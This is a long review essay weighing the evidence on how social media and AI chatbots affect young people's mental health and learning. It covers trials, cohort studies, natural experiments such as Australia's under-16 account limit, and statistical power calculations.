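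Stein also found mistakes in Ferguson's data. In one experiment, some students spent 30 minutes on social media while others sat alone in a room with nothing to do. Ferguson compared the two groups and recorded a large benefit of social media. Stein instead used the change in the social media group's own mood, which had worsened. This measure has no control group, so it is not obviously better, but the substitution alone moved the pooled interval to between 0.002 and 0.210, enough to reverse Ferguson's main finding. After all of Stein's corrections, the average effect was 0.146. It was 0.26 among the 11 trials that measured depression or anxiety, but Ferguson's figure for each trial mixed in other outcomes, and Stein called the evidence from such mixtures very weak.

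A 2025 meta-analysis that Haidt and Rausch cite pooled 32 trials with 5,544 participants and analyzed each outcome separately. It found that restricting social media reduced depression by 0.19 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.28. If 15% of people were above a threshold for depression, an improvement of 0.19 for everyone would reduce that to about 11%. The 0.19 figure is the best single estimate from the trials, but it may be too high. The average trial had about 87 people per group, but a trial needs about 435 to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.19. Most of the trials had roughly a one in four chance. If researchers were less likely to publish trials that found nothing, the pooled figure is inflated. The trials also changed one person's use while their friends' use stayed the same, so they don't measure what would happen if everyone cut back.

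Haidt and Rausch use the same meta-analysis to estimate the effect on a whole population. On a well-being questionnaire with an average of 51 and a standard deviation of 7, about 7.7% of people would score below 41, which suggests depression. If everyone's score rose by 0.22 standard deviations, the meta-analysis's estimate for well-being, that share would fall by about a third, to 5.0%. The arithmetic is right, but the estimate assumes that everyone improves equally, that gains seen after a few weeks last, and that results from trials with many young adults apply to 13-year-olds.

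### Following the same teenagers over time

Cohort studies can test whether heavy use comes before low mood or after it. The psychologist Candice Odgers argued in 2024 that where studies find a link over time, it is because young people who already have problems use social media more, or differently. The newsletter After Babel reviewed the three studies she cited, led by Puukko, Heffer and Hancock, and three others, led by Riehm, Nagata and Grund.

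| Study | Participants | Does more use predict later symptoms? | Do symptoms predict later use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puukko | 2,891 Finnish adolescents | No | Yes, slightly |
| Heffer | 597 Canadian pupils | Not in girls; uncertain in boys (0.145, interval 0.000 to 0.288) | Yes in girls (0.131); not in boys |
| Hancock | 24 pooled studies | No (−0.04, interval −0.14 to 0.05) | No (0.00, interval −0.10 to 0.11) |
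| Riehm | 6,595 American adolescents | Yes (relative risk 1.6 for over three hours a day) | Not tested |
| Nagata | 11,876 American children | Yes after the first year (0.07 and 0.09) | No |
| Grund | Same American cohort as Nagata | Not tested | No (0.01) |

After Babel makes a good case that these studies do not show a purely reverse effect. Puukko's team measured only active use, such as messaging and posting, and Heffer's result for boys is as strong as the reverse result for girls. But the article overstates the opposite case when it says all three other studies found that social media use predicted later symptoms, because Grund's team tested only the reverse path. Orben's own analysis found small effects in both directions. When people used social media more than usual, their life satisfaction a year later was 0.05 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation of extra use.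 The figure for the reverse path was 0.02.

Other cohorts show how much the result depends on the comparison. *The longitudinal impact of social media use on adolescent mental health* (Plackett, Sheringham and Dykxhoorn, 2022) followed 3,228 young people in Britain. Those who used social media for seven or more hours a day at 12 or 13 had more mental health problems two years later than those who used none, but the link weakened after adjustment. In a Melbourne study, Vijayakumar and colleagues still found an increase after adjustment. A year later, across all ages, the heavier users had 6.3 more cases of high depressive symptoms per 100 people than the lightest users.

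Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* describes the largest recent study, in which Qiqi Cheng and other researchers at the University of Manchester surveyed 25,600 pupils in Britain, aged about 12 to 15, every autumn from 2021 to 2023. Like Nagata's team, they used a model that compares each person with their own usual level. Boys and girls who used social media more than usual did not have more emotional difficulties a year later, whether they were posting or only scrolling.

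This is strong evidence against a large effect of a year's extra use on symptoms a year later. But two of the researchers also wrote that banning social media for under-16s was unlikely to affect teenagers' mental health in the long term. The study can't show that, because it would miss a harm that fades within months, and its model estimates effects only from changes in use. If a girl spends five hours a day on social media every year and is less happy every year because of it, the model treats her heavy use and lower happiness as stable traits and doesn't count the harm.

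### What more data would settle

Some of the dispute is about facts. Nagata's team and the Manchester team used the same kind of model and got different answers. Repeating the analysis on several cohorts, with the same questions and ages, would show whether the difference comes from the country, the years or the measures. Better measurement would also help establish the direction of the effect. *Social media use in adolescents with and without mental health conditions* (Fassi, Ferguson and colleagues, 2025) used clinical assessments of 3,340 young people and found that those with a mental health condition spent more time on social media. Social media use could contribute to these conditions, or the conditions could lead to more use, so researchers would need to follow such young people from before they became ill.

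More data could also settle whether longer trials show larger benefits. Testing whether the effects of a one-week and an eight-week break differ by 0.1 standard deviations would take about 12,600 people if each length had its own trial, more than twice the number in all 32 trials combined. Measuring the same people after one week and after eight would take about 2,500 people if their two scores correlated at 0.6.

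Other disagreements are about definitions. Orben and Przybylski asked about all technology, all adolescents and well-being in general, while Twenge and Haidt ask about heavy social media use, girls and depression. A larger sample would make the answer to each question more precise, but it wouldn't settle which one people ought to care about. Haidt and Rausch ask more broadly whether social media is a safe product, and they count sexual extortion and unwanted advances as harms whether or not average mood changes. They treat whether social media caused the rise in teenage depression after 2010 as a separate question. Researchers could at least avoid arguing about definitions after the results are in. One way is to publish a Registered Report, as Fassi and colleagues did, in which a journal reviews the study plan before anyone sees the results.

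The remaining dispute is over how large an effect must be to matter. Ferguson treated anything below *d* = 0.21 as too small. Orben instead used a drop in well-being of half a standard deviation, which some researchers think is about what a person would notice. Her median estimate from diary data implies that a British teenager would need an extra 63 and a half hours of technology use a day to reach that drop, and her most negative estimate implies 11 hours and 14 minutes. At the most negative estimate, five extra hours a day would lower well-being by about 0.22 standard deviations, close to the effect that Haidt and Rausch say would change the number of depressed people by a third.

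Both standards can hide a lot of illness. If every teenager's symptoms worsened by half a standard deviation, the share above a threshold for depression would rise from 15% to nearly 30%. Orben acknowledges that small effects might matter when most of the population is exposed, and that there is no agreed way to decide when they do. Even if everyone accepted 0.2 as the true effect, they could still disagree about whether it matters, because few teenagers would notice the change but it would add tens of thousands of cases per million.

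## Choosing the comparison: trials, policy changes and mass adoption

People arguing over whether an effect of 0.2 matters often overlook which change produced it. In trials of cutting back on social media, the change is one person using less for a few weeks while nearly everyone else carries on. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, argues that small results from such trials are weak evidence against the claim that social media has harmed a generation of teenagers, because that claim concerns a different change.

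Most trials ask people who have used social media for years to stop, but the claim is about what happens when teenagers start. A girl who has spent two years comparing herself with others online may keep the habit after she logs off. Stopping would then help her little, even if starting had harmed her a lot. The same could be true of the girl who confided in a chatbot from 12 to 14, because three weeks without it would not replace the two years of making up with friends that she missed.

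The trials also last for weeks, while teenagers use social media for years. To test the claim on 16-year-olds, researchers would compare two years of use with none. A typical trial instead compares people who continue after two years with people who stop for the last three weeks. A longer break might help more, or the benefit might wear off with the novelty, so short trials could understate or overstate the effect.

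### Local and global effects

Felton's main point is about how many people change. A *local effect* is the effect of changing one person's use while others carry on, and a *global effect* is the effect of changing everyone's use. Suppose *Y*(*u*, *s*) is a pupil's mood score, where *u* is 1 if the pupil uses a chatbot and 0 if not, and *s* is the share of classmates who use one. In a class where everyone uses it, the effects of stopping are

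local effect = *Y*(0, 1) − *Y*(1, 1)

global effect = *Y*(0, 0) − *Y*(1, 1).

In a hypothetical class of 25, the average mood score would be 50 without chatbots, on a scale with a standard deviation of 10. Confiding in a chatbot lowers a pupil's own score by 1 point. If all their classmates do it too, the pupil's score falls by another 4 points, because the classmates get less practice at settling quarrels. The average is therefore 45 when everyone confides in a chatbot. If one average pupil stops, that pupil's score rises to 46, a *d* of 0.1. If the whole class stops, the average rises to 50, a *d* of 0.5.

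The first row of the table shows this case, and the other rows differ only in how classmates' use affects a pupil. All the numbers are invented.

| Effect of classmates' use | Everyone uses | One pupil stops | Everyone stops | Local effect | Global effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers mood by 4 | 45 | 46 | 50 | +1 | +5 |
| Lowers mood by 4, and by 2 more for a pupil who has stopped | 45 | 44 | 50 | −1 | +5 |
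| Raises mood by 0.5 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Raises mood by 2 | 51 | 52 | 50 | +1 | −1 |

In the second row, a pupil who stops alone feels left out, so a trial would find that stopping does harm. Several British teenagers in the UK government's *Social media restriction pilots* (2026) said that the restrictions made them feel isolated, particularly because their friends were not restricted. In the last two rows, classmates who use chatbots benefit others, perhaps because they arrive at school calmer or can explain the homework.

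Recruiting more pupils from the same class does not solve the problem. If 12 of the 25 pupils in the first row stop, they average 47.8 and the other 13 average 47.0. Both groups are better off than before, but a trial measures only the 0.8 difference between them.

Felton describes several ways social media could affect people who don't use it. Friends show them posts, low mood spreads through a group, and people who mostly socialise online leave them fewer chances to meet in person. Institutions also adapt. For example, news outlets publish more bad news because people share it more. But widespread use may also push companies to remove harmful content, which would help.

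### Testing the argument

Felton's argument answers an objection to the claim of harm but isn't evidence for the claim. A trial that finds a gain of 1 point fits three rows of the table, including the one in which a ban would leave pupils worse off. The same argument could be used to dismiss a small trial result for any popular product, harmful or not. Felton acknowledges much of this, says the paper does not fully endorse the claim, and proposes a test. If scale matters, studies that change a whole group's use should find larger effects per person than studies that change one person's.

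The polling firm SMRC and Princeton University ran a trial in Indonesia that compared quitting social media alone with quitting as a household. SMRC's *Efek Media Sosial Terhadap Kesehatan Mental* (2026) reports on 1,502 adult social media users in 30 provincial capitals. The researchers asked 399 of them to give up social media for a month, asked another 701 to do so together with the other adults in their household, and used the remaining 402 as a control group. On a 100-point mental health scale, people who quit alone gained 0.8 points relative to the control group, and people who quit with their household gained 1.6. Only the household result was statistically significant.

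This fits Felton's argument but supports it only weakly. The household group was much larger, so it could reach significance more easily, and by a rough calculation the 0.8-point gap between the two versions is no bigger than its standard error. But Felton notes that only about a third of the other household members complied, so the trial may understate the gain when a whole household complies.

Evidence from schools does not show the larger effect that Felton's argument implies. National Elf Service's *Smartphone bans in schools are not associated with better mental wellbeing* summarises a 2025 British study by Goodyear and colleagues, which found that wellbeing was no better in schools that restricted phones. These rules apply to every pupil at once, but pupils can make up the lost phone time after school, so the study is weak evidence about the effect of a change that lasts all day.

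### Randomising whole groups

In a *cluster-randomised trial*, researchers assign whole groups, such as schools, to conditions. Pupils who stop using a chatbot do so along with their schoolmates, so the trial comes closer to measuring a global effect.

The price is a much larger sample. Pupils at the same school resemble one another, so each extra pupil adds less information than a pupil from somewhere else would. Statisticians measure this resemblance by the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variance in the outcome that lies between schools. With *m* pupils per school and an intraclass correlation of *ρ*, the trial needs

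1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

times as many pupils as one that randomises individuals. For 100 pupils per school and a correlation of 0.02, that is 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98. Detecting a *d* of 0.05 takes about 6,280 children per group if researchers randomise individuals. It takes about 18,700 per group if they randomise schools, or 187 schools per group. Testing more pupils at each school helps only up to a point, because even with unlimited pupils per school the trial would need about 126 schools per group.

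Few teams could recruit that many schools. *Efficacy of a school-based, universal prevention programme for depression and anxiety*, an Australian trial that ran from 2022 to 2024, had ten schools. Its team dropped the requirement for at least 70 Year 8 pupils per school because recruitment was difficult.

Clusters can be smaller than a school. Schmidt-Persson, Gejl and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of reducing screen media use on mental health, sleep, physical activity*, describe a Danish trial that will randomise 80 groups of two to six friends aged 13 to 24. They argue that asking one teenager to cut back while close friends carry on is artificial and answers the wrong question. For four weeks, half the groups will limit their phones to an hour a day and other screens to 14 hours a week. If the groups average four friends, the trial will have about 320 people, enough to reliably detect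 only effects of about 0.3 standard deviations or more.

A larger trial in Bradford, England, started enrolling pupils in September 2026. According to ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026), an entry in a public register of trials, the team plans to randomise 30 to 36 school year groups with 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15. For six weeks, an app will limit half of them to an hour of social media a day, with none between 9 p.m. and 7 a.m. With an intraclass correlation of 0.02, the trial could reliably detect a *d* of about 0.16, which is enough to find the average 0.28 reduction in anxiety seen in earlier trials, but not an effect of 0.05. Comparing year groups within the same school should improve the precision somewhat, though pupils will still be affected by the social media use of friends in other years.

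Trials need even more schools when compliance is low. If only a third of pupils follow the rule and the average effect falls to a third of its full-compliance size, the trial needs nine times as many schools. But a cluster trial needs fewer schools if the global effect is larger than the local one. Detecting a *d* of 0.1 takes 47 schools per group, compared with 187 for a *d* of 0.05.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

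In a *natural experiment*, an event or rule changes people's exposure for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Facebook's early rollout is an example. The site opened to Harvard students in February 2004, then to other colleges in stages, and to the general public in September 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin matched Facebook's arrival dates at 775 colleges to 17 rounds of a national survey of students' health.

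They used a method called *difference-in-differences*. Suppose depression rises from 25% to 28% at a college that gets Facebook between two surveys, and from 24% to 25% at a college that doesn't have it yet. Depression rose 3 points at the first college and 1 point at the second, so the estimated effect of Facebook is 2 points.

Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. They estimated that this was equivalent to about 2 extra cases of depression per 100 students, from a baseline of 25 per 100, and to about 22% of the effect of losing a job. The harm was greatest among students whose sex, age and other fixed traits predicted a higher risk of mental illness, and it seemed to grow over the two and a half years covered by the data. The effect was also stronger for students who lived off campus or did not belong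 to a fraternity or sorority, and Facebook changed students' beliefs about how much their peers drank. Braghieri and colleagues concluded that the site made it easier for students to compare themselves unfavourably with others.

The method assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that students' mental health would have changed by the same amount at both kinds of college if Facebook had not arrived. Because it compares only changes, it is not biased if the early colleges always had more students with depression, but it could be if depression was already rising faster there. The team allowed for steady differences in trend between colleges that got Facebook at different times. They also compared students at the same college, in the same survey, who had had access for different lengths of time. A sudden shock that hit each college just as Facebook arrived could still bias the results, but that is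 unlikely with so many colleges.

This study comes closer than the trials to the comparison that Felton wants, since whole colleges started using the site and students kept using it for months or years. Its estimate of 0.085 standard deviations is only somewhat larger than those of the trials. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025) reports that emotional state improved by 0.060 standard deviations among people who left Facebook for six weeks before the 2020 American election, and by 0.041 among people who left Instagram. The two studies differ in age group, year and outcome, so the gap between their estimates can't show how much scale matters. The Facebook of 2004 also lacked news pages and many later features, and its users were college students, not 12-year-olds.

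The spread of broadband allows a similar comparison, because fast connections reached some places before others. Braghieri and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Donati and others, which found that high-speed internet increased mental disorders among young adults in Italy. The main worry is again that the parallel trends assumption may not hold, since companies have reasons to connect some places first. Broadband also brings games, video, social media and other online activities all at once, so the study's result cannot show which of them caused the harm.

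### Australia's account limit

On 10 December 2025, Australia began requiring major social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, is studying the effects with Stanford University and a panel of outside experts. eSafety's *Social media age restrictions evaluation* describes a plan to follow more than 4,000 children, and a parent of each, for over two years. The team is using surveys, interviews, linked school and health data, and phone-use records from children who agree to share them. It surveyed families before the limit took effect, which evaluations of sudden changes often can't do.

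The table shows the first results, from March and April 2026. The two rows on messaging and parents come from *Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In*, by the Stanford group at the Tech Impact and Policy Center. The other rows come from eSafety's *Early days, early insights*. The follow-up reached only about 1,000 of the families.

| Measure | Before the limit | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 10–15 with an account on a restricted platform | 52% | 42% |
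| Used a restricted platform | Almost 86% | Just over 81% |
| Used social media at least daily | 61% | 58% |
| Used messaging platforms at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Parents unaware of their child's social media use | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Time spent on sport and with family and friends barely changed, and neither did problems such as going without sleep to stay online. Children played online games more often. Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, reports no statistically significant change in their use of AI chatbots, so there was no sign that they had replaced social media with chatbots.

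An independent study from the University of Newcastle in Australia found even less change. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85% of the under-16s among its 408 participants were still using restricted platforms after three months. eSafety found that few children used workarounds, but the Newcastle team found that 15% to 19% of adolescents used fake accounts. Part of the gap may arise because eSafety counted accounts with a false age separately from workarounds. eSafety also found that half of those who kept an account said the platform had never checked their age.

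With so little change in use, the evaluation is unlikely to show how social media affects children. Suppose using it lowers a child's mood by a *d* of 0.2. If use falls by five percentage points, the average mood of all children improves by only 0.01. To detect that, researchers would need to measure about 63,000 children before and after, if the two scores correlate at 0.6. Comparing the children who lost their accounts with those who kept them would not help much, because the two groups may differ in age, parental supervision or how much they wanted to stay.

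The evaluation also lacks an obvious control group, since the rule reached every Australian under 16 on the same day. By the follow-up, children were several months older and in a new school year. Use normally rises with age, so the rule may have reduced it by more than the table suggests. People just over 16 are one possible comparison. In the Newcastle study, their daily use rose while that of 14- and 15-year-olds fell slightly, but the sample was small, and the rule may have affected the older teenagers too, since many have friends it covers.

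Other countries may provide a better comparison. Xinhua lists Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye among those moving towards similar laws. If the laws start at different times, researchers could compare countries much as Braghieri and colleagues compared colleges, as long as each country asks children the same questions beforehand. Indonesia already has a limit for platforms it considers high-risk. Mathai, in *Indonesia blocks 4.8 million underage social media accounts*, reports that platforms there removed or deactivated that many suspected accounts in three months, though the platforms did the checking themselves. Australia's figures show that counting removed accounts is no substitute for surveying use.

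The Australian results show how this law worked in its first months, which is what a government needs to know first. A much clearer test of social media's effects may come later if platforms start checking ages consistently. The official review of the law is due to begin in 2027, before the study ends.

### Imitating a trial, and comparing siblings

When researchers can't run a trial and no rule change offers a comparison, they can use *target trial emulation*, in which they specify a randomised trial and then analyse observational data to imitate it. For chatbots, a team might start with 12-year-olds in a cohort study who have never confided in one. It would compare those who start within the next six months with those who don't, follow both groups from the same date, and test their social skills at 14. It would adjust for loneliness, friendships and family circumstances measured before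 that date.

Analysing cohort data as if they came from a trial avoids some common mistakes. Comparing current users with non-users, for example, leaves out the children who tried a chatbot, felt worse and stopped, which makes chatbots look better than they are. A similar problem affected research on hormone therapy after menopause, where observational studies suggested a heart benefit that a large trial did not find. When Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed one of those studies in 2008 as if it were a trial, much of the disagreement disappeared. Researchers have since applied the method to young people's AI use.

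Emulation cannot remove confounding by unmeasured factors, such as bullying that begins between survey rounds. It also imitates a trial of individuals, so it estimates roughly a local effect. Felton makes the same point about most observational studies of social media, which compare teenagers who live among other users.

Comparing siblings removes some unmeasured confounding. Siblings share parents, a home and many of their genes, so these shared factors cannot explain why the one who confided in a chatbot has weaker social skills than the one who did not. But whatever led one of them to confide, such as shyness or a bad year at school, may also explain the difference.

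Errors in measuring use also shrink the estimated effect more in a sibling comparison than in an ordinary one. Suppose siblings' real use correlates at 0.6, and half of the variation in reported use is error. An ordinary comparison would show half of the true effect per hour. A sibling comparison would show only 0.4/(0.4 + 1), or 29%, because siblings differ less in their real use but just as much in their errors. If one child's chatbot use changes how the siblings get on, the comparison will miss that effect. Siblings also reach the same age in different years. ChatGPT did not exist when a boy turned 12 in 2021 but did when his sister turned 12 in 2025, and much else had changed by then.

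### Comparisons that AI offers

Several events in the spread of AI could serve as natural experiments or trials. The table classifies them by Felton's three distinctions.

| Event | Starting or stopping | Whose use changes | How long the comparison lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools adopt an AI tool at different times | Starting | Whole schools | Until the last school adopts it |
| A companion app bars minors | Stopping | All minors on that app | Open-ended, if the company enforces it |
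| A chatbot goes down or a country blocks it | Stopping | Nearly all its users | Hours to weeks |
| A provider withholds a feature at random | Usually starting | Scattered individuals | Until the provider releases it to everyone |

Staged adoption by schools is the closest parallel to Facebook's staggered arrival at colleges. If a school district gave a tutoring chatbot to 20 schools one September and 20 more the next, in random order, it would create a year-long cluster-randomised trial. With 100 pupils tested at each school, the trial could reliably detect a *d* of about 0.15. If keen schools went first instead, researchers would have to assume that the two groups' results would otherwise have followed parallel trends. Either way, the comparison would measure only the effect of the school's tool, since pupils in both groups could still use other chatbots at home.

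Restrictions on companion apps matter most for girls who confide in chatbots. Character.AI, which lets users talk to characters created by other users, ended open-ended conversations for under-18s on 25 November 2025. Researchers could compare 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds before and after that date, but *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes that enforcement is weak and that young people can sign up with a false age. This would make the comparison less reliable, as it has in Australia.

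Users' accounts also suggest that stopping can itself be harmful. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) describes teenagers who felt the restrictions took away a way of coping, and who wanted targeted limits, time to adjust and alternatives. These accounts can't show how common the distress was or how long it lasted. Even if many teenagers felt worse after losing a companion, they might still have been better off if they had never started using one.

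Italy's government banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 over data privacy, creating a longer outage of about four weeks. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared software developers in Italy with similar developers in France or Portugal, both when the ban started and when it ended, to estimate its effects on their productivity and learning. The same design could show whether pupils hand in less homework when a chatbot is unavailable, which would be a useful measure of reliance, but it could not detect a loss of skill that takes two years to develop.

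Providers could run the largest trials. If a company with two million teenage users withheld a new memory feature from a random 1% of them, and all two million answered a mood questionnaire, it could reliably detect an effect of 0.02 standard deviations. But the trial would measure the effect of one feature on scattered individuals, not the effect of chatbots on a generation. Companies also launch features in one country at a time. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used such a launch of an AI writing tool, with Australia as the control for the United States, Britain and Canada. A staged launch of an AI companion for teenagers would allow the same analysis.

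Researchers have also used the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Because it reached most countries at once, they could not compare places that got it early with places that got it late, so some compared tasks instead. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) compares courses in which students could easily substitute AI for their own ability with courses in which they could not, before and after the release. It acknowledges that teachers have since changed their policies and grading, which could affect the results.

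*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compared the time students spent on math word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, with the time they spent on graph problems, which are harder to hand over. After the chatbot's release, time on word problems fell relative to graph problems, by a modest 9.0% over 11 quarters in middle school and by more in high school and college. A weaker year group or a faster syllabus should have affected both kinds of problem, so AI is the most likely explanation, although its use is inferred from the timing.

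Because this design compares tasks, it works even when every pupil uses AI, as long as some of the work remains hard to hand over to it. It would not work for mood or social skill, which can't be divided into problems a chatbot can solve and problems it can't.

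## What studies of AI and young people have found so far

The clearest evidence that AI can hold back young people's learning comes from a randomised trial of mathematics practice. Lee (2026), in *Beta Testing Childhood*, describes how Bastani and colleagues divided nearly 1,000 high-school pupils, aged about 16, into three groups. One practised with unrestricted access to the language model GPT-4, one used a "GPT Tutor" that gave hints instead of answers, and one had no AI. During practice, the GPT-4 group did much better than the group without AI. Once the researchers took AI away, the GPT-4 group scored 17% lower than the group that had never had it, while the GPT Tutor group scored no worse.

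A school that looked only at practice marks would have concluded that GPT-4 was helping. The hint-giving tutor's results also suggest that the loss came from getting answers on demand, so a different design could avoid it.

The 17% is relative to the score of the pupils without AI, so it doesn't convert directly into a standardised effect. With a standard deviation of 20 marks, it would be a *d* of 0.5 if those pupils averaged 60 marks, but only about 0.26 if they averaged 30. With about 330 pupils per group, the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect was a *d* of 0.22, or larger if the team assigned whole classes. The trial was therefore too small to reliably detect a subtle loss. Its pupils were also all of similar age.

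Lee calls the result a "long-term capability deficit" and asks what the same loss would look like in a seven-year-old whose working memory is still developing. The trial shows that pupils learned less while practising with GPT-4, but it doesn't show whether the loss lasts. Later lessons might close the gap, or it might widen if the next topic builds on this one. Lee's question about younger children is a good one, but it can't be answered from a trial of 16-year-olds.

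Lee cites a study by Wright and colleagues as evidence that lost practice can matter for years. They followed 667 primary-age children through the COVID-19 pandemic. The children lost an estimated 11 to 12 months of growth in executive function, the ability to hold information in mind, resist impulses and switch between tasks, because of school closures. Growth then resumed at only 65% to 74% of its earlier rate. But the closures took away teachers, classmates and routine all at once, so the study is weak evidence about the effects of chatbots.

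*Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025) surveys research on AI's cognitive effects and includes examples of both gains and losses in learning. In one, students who practised with AI-written questions retained 89% of the material, compared with 73% for students who didn't. In another, Indonesian high-school pupils who used a reading platform that adapts to each reader understood texts better than a control group. But students who wrote essays with a language model's help remembered less of what they had just written. As in the trial by Bastani and colleagues, AI seems to help when it makes students do more of the thinking and to hurt when it does the thinking for them. None of these examples shows how long the gains or losses last.

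### Mood and loneliness in adults

Most of the better studies of mood have tested adults. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They found no significant effect of these conditions on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

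Every group used a chatbot, so the trial would have found no difference if all the versions made people equally lonely. The result therefore doesn't show that chatbots are harmless. The trial could reliably detect differences between the three ways of talking only if they had a *d* of about 0.22 or larger.

Adults who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), a review of the evidence for designers and policymakers, treats this as support for the idea that humanlike chatbots may harm adolescents, but warns that findings in adults don't automatically apply to them. The cause is unclear even in adults, because the participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may have talked longer.

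Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, came closer to measuring the effect of AI use itself. They recruited 625 American adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for work and other practical tasks. Software blocked more than 30 AI assistants for two weeks in one group and for one day in the control group. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also saw more people in person. Their general mood didn't change significantly.

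In 7.7% of the written comments from the two-week group, participants mentioned turning to friends, family or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. This matters for teenagers because far more of them use chatbots for schoolwork than for comfort. We can only guess whether the adult result applies to them. Their friendships are less settled than adults', but they see their classmates every day whether or not they use AI.

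The estimate is also uncertain. From the published *p* value, I estimate that the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect was about 0.13, so it had about a 60% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10. Participants knew which group they were in, and anyone who expected a break from AI to help may have answered accordingly. Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference in loneliness had grown to 0.16, but by then 24% of the two-week group and 34% of the control group had stopped answering. If the lonelier members of the two-week group were the ones who left, that difference would overstate the benefit.

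Depression is better studied, though with less control. In *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) analysed survey data from American adults as though it came from a randomised trial. People who used generative AI at least several times a week scored 0.18 points lower on a 27-point depression questionnaire at follow-up than people who used it less. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.94 points lower to 0.59 points higher.

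The researchers concluded that AI use is unlikely to increase depressive symptoms in most American adults. That is reasonable for large effects, but if the standard deviation is about 6 points, the interval still includes a harm of *d* = 0.10, which is large enough to matter across a population. Only 3,109 of the 19,099 people surveyed at the start returned for follow-up, and the surveys spanned less than seven months.

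*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, an earlier study by the same group, compared 20,847 people at one point in time. Daily users had 30% greater odds of at least moderate depression, and the link was stronger among younger users. That difference corresponds to a *d* of about 0.14, or a little under 0.9 points on the same questionnaire, just outside the later study's interval. So part of the earlier link probably arose because depressed people use AI more. The comparison is rough because the earlier study looked at daily use and the later one at use several times a week.

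### A year with a chatbot

Two survey studies followed people who use chatbots for company over about a year, long enough to detect a harm that takes months to develop. Folk and Dunn, in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, studied adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia. According to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 people answered at least one of the study's four surveys and 979 answered all four.

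The result depended on the measure. People who used chatbots more for company became lonelier, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. Chatbot use had no significant effect on a broader and more stable measure of social connection, but people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. The broader measure deserves more trust because a bad day can easily change the answer to one question. But it could average away a specific feeling that the single question picked up, as pooled measures of well-being may have done in the dispute over social media.

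*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, partly because people had less contact with other humans. This is close to the mechanism in the example of the girl who confides in a chatbot. But only 439 of the 1,182 users answered the second survey a year later, and the study's statistical correction for dropout cannot fully recover how the other 63% would have answered.

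Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study of nearly 2,000 users of the companion app Replika. The Finnish researchers compared users' Reddit posts from the year before and the year after they first mentioned Replika, and avoided dropout because the posts already existed. The later posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. The researchers also compared these people with similar users, but a person may well turn to Replika just as a relationship ends, and their earlier posts wouldn't necessarily reveal the breakup.

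Chatbots can also make people feel better, at least for a while. In a three-week randomised trial, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, people who used ChatGPT or a purpose-built therapy chatbot had fewer depressive symptoms than people who received nothing. This need not conflict with the loneliness results, since someone may get quick relief from a chatbot and still lose touch with friends over the following year.

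*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed the same students three times and found signs of both benefit and harm. Students who felt more supported by chatbots were less lonely at the next survey but also more anxious around other people, and the anxious students later became lonelier. The study measured how supported students felt, not how much they used a chatbot, so it can't show what would happen if they used one less.

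### Teenagers

Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* and called the longitudinal evidence on adolescents especially limited. For mood and anxiety, they cite one study that followed adolescents over time, *AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024).

Huang's team surveyed 3,843 Chinese pupils, with an average age of 13, in the spring and autumn of 2022. They asked five questions about dependence on AI, such as whether pupils had tried to cut down and failed. The share classed as dependent rose from 17% to 24%. Pupils who were more depressed in spring were more dependent on AI in autumn (coefficient 0.104), but those who were more dependent in spring were not significantly more depressed in autumn (0.018).

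The paper concludes that "excessive panic" about AI dependence is unnecessary, but its evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, for three reasons. ChatGPT was released only at the end of November 2022, so pupils were mostly describing voice assistants such as Siri and simpler chatbots. The half-year follow-up is also short for a harm that may take years to appear. Finally, the upper end of the confidence interval is about 0.045, which is a small effect on the paper's own scale rather than zero.

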